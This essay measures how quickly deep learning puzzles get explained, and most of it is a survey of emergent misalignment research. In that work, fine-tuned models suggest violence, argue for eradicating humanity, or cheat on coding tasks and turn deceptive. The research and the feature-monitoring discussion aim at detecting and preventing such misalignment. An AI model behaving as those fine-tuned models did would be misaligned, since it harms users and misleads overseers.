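Reviewers sometimes reward a simple experiment, especially a surprising one. The random-label paper scored 10, 9 and 10 at ICLR 2017 and won a best paper award. Hartford's presentation on the paper, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, quotes the summary of its reviews, which called the work "groundbreaking" and predicted that it would inspire many others. The paper posed a puzzle and ruled out some answers without offering a new theory, so reviewers don't always insist on a solution.

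Researchers find it harder to get credit for work done between discovering a surprising phenomenon and proving a theorem about it. Telgarsky asks where anyone could publish a speculative theory of generalisation, and suggests that conferences should protect unpopular topics and slower work. Jeffares and van der Schaar would like journals and conferences to give more recognition to studies that only map when a phenomenon does and doesn't appear. Researchers need these studies to know exactly what an explanation has to cover, even though the studies don't explain the phenomenon themselves.

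## How the choice of standard changes the apparent pace

Power and colleagues reported grokking in January 2022. Liu and colleagues published a simplified model of it in May 2022, Nanda and colleagues found the circuit in January 2023, and Varma and colleagues confirmed new predictions in September 2023. A phenomenon's lag is the time between its first report and its explanation under a stated standard. For grokking, the lag is 4 months if a simplified model counts as an explanation, 12 months if the standard requires finding the circuit, and 20 months if it requires confirming new predictions.

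### Six phenomena with dates

The table gives the lags for six phenomena, with the number of months in brackets. Dates are those of the first versions on arXiv, where most researchers in the field post their papers before publication. Each lag runs from the paper that gave the phenomenon its present name or form to the first time somebody met the standard for the main claim. For double descent, the main claim is the peak and second fall, and for the edge of stability it is the hovering. If a relevant calculation is older than the paper that starts the lag, it counts from when somebody applied it to the phenomenon.

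| First report | Toy reproduction | Analytic derivation | Mechanistic identification | Prediction of new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double descent, Dec 2018 | Dec 2018 (0): random-feature models in the first report | Mar 2019 (3): exact curve for linear regression | Not met: no tested mechanism in a deep network | Mar 2020 (15): a tuned penalty removes the peak in neural networks too |
| Scaling laws, Jan 2020 | Apr 2020 (3): small networks that imitate other networks | Feb 2021 (13): power laws in simplified models | Not met: many candidate causes, none singled out | Not met: exponents still have to be measured |
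| Neural collapse, Aug 2020 | Nov 2020 (3): free features collapse in simulations | Dec 2020 (4): proof that the simplex is optimal | Not met: the proof omits the layers that produce the features | Jan 2021 (5): small classes merge in unbalanced data |
| Edge of stability, Feb 2021 | Oct 2022 (20): a simple function and quadratic models | Sep 2022 (19): feedback equations for one unstable direction | Sep 2022 (19): the measured feedback matches real runs | Oct 2024 (44): central flows predict the path |
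| Grokking, Jan 2022 | May 2022 (4): simplified model | Oct 2022 (9): solvable rule-learning models | Jan 2023 (12): circuit for modular addition | Sep 2023 (20): ungrokking |
| Emergent misalignment, Feb 2025 | Jun 2025 (4): small models with minimal fine-tuning | Not met: no solved setting that produces it | Jun 2025 (4): steering one feature controls it | Not met: forecasts come from fitted models |
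| **Phenomena explained** | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| **Median lag, explained cases only** | 3.5 | 9 | 12 | 17.5 |
| **Median lag, other cases still running in Dec 2026** | 3.5 | 11 | at least 47.5 | 21 to 32 |

Some of these dates come from less famous papers. Žunkovič and Ilievski solved the rule-learning models of grokking, and Lu and Steinerberger proved that the simplex is optimal for neural collapse. Fang and colleagues used free features to predict that when some classes have far fewer examples than others, the network's weights for the small classes end up pointing the same way, and then confirmed this in experiments. For scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues reported the phenomenon, Sharma and Kaplan proposed the toy model, and Bahri and colleagues gave the derivation. An earlier paper could have met some of these standards without becoming well known, so the lags are best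 read as upper limits.

Several entries are judgement calls. Žunkovič and Ilievski's models are much simpler than the networks that grok. Requiring a proof about neural networks would move the date to November 2023, with Lyu and colleagues' paper, and lengthen the lag from 9 months to 22. Counting the reproduction of emergent misalignment as a toy one is generous, because even its smallest models had first learned from large amounts of ordinary text.

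### Counting the cases that are still open

If we go by toy reproduction, researchers have explained all six phenomena, typically within four months. If we go by mechanistic identification, they have explained half of them, and those took a median of 12 months.

The 12-month figure is misleading because it leaves out every phenomenon that nobody has explained yet. By December 2026, double descent had lacked a known mechanism for 96 months, scaling laws for 83 and neural collapse for 76. With these included, the middle two of the six lags are 19 months and at least 76, so the median is at least 47.5 months. This minimum rises by half a month for each month that neural collapse stays unexplained.

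For prediction, the median rises from 17.5 months to between 21 and 32 months, depending on when somebody meets the standard for emergent misalignment, which has been open for 22 months. The same six phenomena can therefore support the claim that deep learning puzzles take a few months to explain or that they take about four years.

None of this measures the pace of the whole field, because these phenomena are famous and fame attracts people who try to explain them. Jeffares and van der Schaar counted 7,272 citations, as of June 2025, to the papers that introduced double descent, grokking and lottery tickets. An obscure puzzle might take much longer to explain. Looking only at famous puzzles could also make the field seem slower than it is, because a puzzle that somebody explains within a week may never become famous.

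Six cases are also too few for a stable median. Removing emergent misalignment alone raises the median for mechanisms already found from 12 months to 15.5. The table also can't show whether explanations are arriving faster, because the newest phenomena are too recent to have long lags. Measuring the trend would require a random sample of phenomena from each year, with the same number of years allowed for explaining each one.

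### What makes the pace look faster or slower

The field looks fastest when we measure the time to the first claimed explanation, whether or not it lasts. Elhage and colleagues' account of polysemantic neurons appeared in September 2022 and would have counted as an explanation for four years, until the work on individual neurons in 2026 undermined most of it.

Counting only the easiest component has a similar effect. For the edge of stability, the first report predicted how momentum moves the threshold, so the lag for prediction could be entered as 0 months instead of 44. But this prediction covers only where the sharpness stops rising, and doesn't explain why training does not diverge there. The table's standard is also too lenient for this phenomenon, because it leaves out the rise in sharpness, which is unexplained. If an explanation had to cover both the rise and the lack of divergence,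 only two of the six phenomena would have a mechanism, and the median lag with open cases included would be at least 73 months.

The pace also looks faster if people count dissolved puzzles as explained. Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities in June 2022, and in April 2023, only 10 months later, Schaeffer and colleagues attributed them to the choice of metric. Ten months is a fair estimate of how long it took to explain the jumps in their arithmetic tasks, but the steady improvement underneath is still unexplained.

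The field looks slower if explanations are timed from an obscure precursor. Timing double descent from Manfred Opper's work would lengthen the lag before the derivation of March 2019 from three months to nearly thirty years. This would be unfair, since few deep learning researchers knew that there was anything to explain, and the early work already included much of the mathematics. The choice is harder for scaling laws. Hestness and colleagues reported power laws for several kinds of network in December 2017, 25 months before the paper that made such laws famous. Starting there would be reasonable, and would lengthen the lag before the derivation from 13 months to 38.

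Progress also looks slow when people enlarge a question after part of it has been answered. Theorists derived the geometry of neural collapse within four months, and then people asked for a derivation that includes the whole network, which took years. Such harder questions are good ones, but each should be timed from when it was asked, or a field that keeps asking them will seem never to answer any.

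### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, the newest of the six, shows that an early explanation may settle little. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code that nobody had asked for. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick cash and arguing for eradicating humanity. Fine-tuning on insecure code presented as teaching material didn't have this effect, so the cause seemed to be what the code implied about its author, not the code alone.

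The obvious thing to explain is why training on one narrow task changes a model's behaviour on nearly everything else. Within four months, researchers had reproduced the effect on a smaller scale and proposed a mechanism. Turner and colleagues produced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and also by making the simplest possible change to a single weight matrix.

OpenAI announced the mechanism on 18 June 2025 in *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization*. In the accompanying paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features. They picked out 1,000 features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice, then artificially strengthened each one to see its effect. Ten of them controlled misalignment most strongly.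 The strongest normally responds to speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

On this account, a model learns many kinds of character from its training text, including villains. The model can easily get better at giving bad advice by making a villainous character more active. But that character also has views on politics, money and humanity, so the model's answers on those subjects change too.

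This account meets the standard of mechanistic identification, but later work showed that it was incomplete. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that other features become less active during the fine-tuning, and that restoring some of them also realigns the model.

#### How well the mechanism has held up

The strongest support for the persona account comes from a test on a model that was not yet misaligned. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same text twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one. The differences in the model's internal activity lay along much the same few directions whether the subject was code or something else. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing those directions at every step. Misaligned answers fell from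 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

This shows that the relevant structure existed before the bad fine-tuning, at least in this one model. But it is too blunt a remedy, because it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering single features could likewise cause or reverse misalignment in four other open models. A search of a million web documents for text that activates these features found recurring stories about villains and domination.

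The mechanism may also involve the same parts in different models. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned one small model separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked its attention heads, the units that make up each attention layer, by how strongly each pushed the model towards misalignment. Three heads were among the top five in every version. Restoring the top five to their original behaviour reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical version and from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one. This worked clearly better than restoring random heads, but the final test used only nine prompts, and a good deal of misalignment remained.

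All three of those datasets consist of advice, and the kind of data matters. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the internal directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar, but that neither had much in common with the direction for insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. Changing the format of the training data between advice and code, while keeping the content, reduced misalignment by about half on average. So a single "misalignment direction" doesn't explain every case. There may be several mechanisms, or one that looks different depending on the data.

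#### How stable the phenomenon is

Researchers also disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Stopping fine-tuning early avoided it in most cases while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. The original control failed in Nadaf's model, where the versions trained on "educational" insecure code gave at least as many misaligned answers as the others.

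A related puzzle has been partly solved. Wang and colleagues almost entirely realigned a misaligned GPT-4o with just 120 examples of secure code, which suggested that the damage was shallow. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similar rapid recovery in another model, trained on financial advice, but noticed that their good answers were much longer than their bad ones. After they made the lengths similar, most of the apparent recovery disappeared. Anyone repeating the GPT-4o test should therefore control for length, though this result doesn't show that the 120 examples failed there.

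Part of the trouble is measurement. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) separately measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. They note that the rival explanations make competing predictions, but that each group has tested its own explanation on different data and models. In November 2026, 17 months after researchers had found a feature that controls the behaviour, the paper concluded that why narrow fine-tuning generalises so broadly "remains open".

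The missing derivation would have to show why gradient descent produces the broad change rather than a narrow one. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes one proposal, by Soligo and colleagues, that the broad solution is more stable and reaches a lower loss than a solution confined to the training task. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning-rate schedules to steer a model towards a narrower solution, and none clearly reduced misalignment while fitting the training data equally well. This result fits the proposal but doesn't prove that training can't reach a narrow solution.

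#### What researchers can predict

By late 2026, researchers could predict a fair amount about emergent misalignment before fine-tuning a model. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's internal response to each test question before fine-tuning, and could use it to account for 20% to 50% of the later variation in how well-aligned its answers were. Li and colleagues measured how close each question was to the training data inside the original model. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers later, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 (−1 would be a perfect relationship) over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure somewhat overstates the relationship because it uses each model's best layer and averages the questions in groups, but many other layers showed the same pattern.

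Whole datasets are harder to judge. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) argues that neither people nor leading language models can reliably spot the warning signs by reading the training data. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) posed more than 5,000 forecasting questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset would noticeably increase a particular failure, such as deception. Leading models did little better than chance when asked directly. A simple statistical model that combined an AI auditor's ratings of the data with how often the failure usually appears did better. Given one case that went wrong and one that didn't, it rated the first as riskier 80% of the time, even when the models and datasets were new to it.

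These forecasts are useful, but like a fitted scaling law, they don't meet the fourth standard, because the researchers estimated the statistical model's weights from earlier results instead of deriving them from an explanation. The model does rely heavily on one input from the persona account, which is how strongly the data push towards misbehaviour of any kind. If we count that as a prediction from the persona account, the lag is 19 months.

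### Which standard a safety decision needs

Suppose a company discovers that its fine-tuned model gives dangerous medical advice. To correct this behaviour, it may only need to know the mechanism. Engineers can weaken the responsible feature and check whether the model gives better answers to the same medical questions, without knowing why gradient descent strengthened that feature. They need to find the feature in the model they are repairing, because Li and colleagues' experiment shows that a direction from another training set can make things worse. Sometimes they can correct the behaviour without knowing the mechanism, by retraining on good answers or stopping the training earlier.

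A company deciding whether to release a model also has to consider failures that nobody has seen. Finding the mechanism behind one kind of harmful answer doesn't rule out another kind that works differently. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was a relatively easy test, since they already knew about the behaviour, could detect it with an automatic grader and could compare the model before and after a short period of training.

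They do report a promising sign that a mechanism found by studying one behaviour can help detect others. A model trained to cheat on programming problems scored 0% on their main test of misalignment, but its toxic persona feature had become more active, and other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, a level at which the main test detected no change. A company could monitor the feature for signs of misalignment, but seeing no increase would be only weak evidence of safety, because nobody knows how many kinds of failure would leave the feature unaffected.

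To rule failures out, the company needs forecasts of "no failure" to be reliable. Chen and colleagues' forecaster is right about 70% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad outcomes. Suppose it is equally good at recognising both, and is applied to 1,000 cases in which 220 will go wrong, roughly the share in their original test set. It would catch 154 of the 220 and miss 66. It would clear those 66 along with 546 of the 780 harmless cases, so about 11% of the 612 cleared cases would go wrong, compared with 22% of cases with no forecast at all. Halving the risk is valuable when choosing training data, but it's far too little to justify skipping the tests after training.

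Even these figures cover only 16 kinds of failure, which the researchers listed in advance and measured with multiple-choice questions. Chen and colleagues leave unknown failures to future work, and suggest withholding some kinds of failure while building the forecaster, then checking whether it still gives a warning. That would be a much better test of whether the forecaster can support a safety decision, though somebody would still have thought of the withheld failures beforehand.

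A derivation could also help regulators. Simon and colleagues argue that it is difficult to regulate a technology we can't describe clearly, and they hope a theory will identify the variables that matter. If someone proved which properties of a dataset keep a change narrow, a regulator could ask companies to measure them. Somebody would still have to check that the theorem's assumptions held for each company's model.

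### When AI makes proofs cheap

Derivations are likely to become much quicker, because AI is now very good at proving theorems. In *AI #170*, thezvi reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős, and that an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. Anthropic's Mythos can also disprove it, sometimes by a different argument.

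Suppose an AI system could derive each new phenomenon in a simplified network within a week of the first report. The median lag for derivations would fall from 9 months to almost nothing, but we might know no more about real networks. A computer can check that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that a trained network satisfies them. When proofs were hard to produce, theorists had a reason to choose carefully which simplified network to solve. If proofs become easy, someone can accommodate a phenomenon by trying a hundred sets of assumptions and publishing the one that gives the right curve, along with a valid proof.

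Theoretical computer scientists already face a version of this problem. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee of STOC, one of their leading conferences, says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Its experimental rules allow authors to use AI but require each submission to include a video of an author explaining the work.

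The video requirement makes sense for deep learning theory too, because much of the value of a derivation is in seeing which assumption produces the result, as Hastie and colleagues did for double descent. A proof that nobody can follow would meet the standard of analytic derivation without helping anyone see this.

The mathematician Daniel Litt suggests that mathematicians could remain the "locus of understanding" once AI is better at every area of mathematics. thezvi thinks AI will fairly soon be better at understanding too, though people might insist on keeping the role anyway. If AI does become better at understanding, it could explain its own proofs, and a person who followed the explanation would benefit as much as from a human author's. The video rule would then test whether a person has followed it.

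AI can also help researchers meet the other standards sooner. Chen and colleagues expect AI systems to run their own fine-tuning experiments, and such systems could also test mechanisms and predictions. Shorter lags there would be better evidence of progress, because training a new network can show that an AI system's prediction about it was wrong. To keep the derivation column informative, one could measure the lag until somebody compares the derived result with a trained neural network. This would lengthen the lag from 4 months to about 5 for neural collapse, and from 3 months to 15 for double descent.
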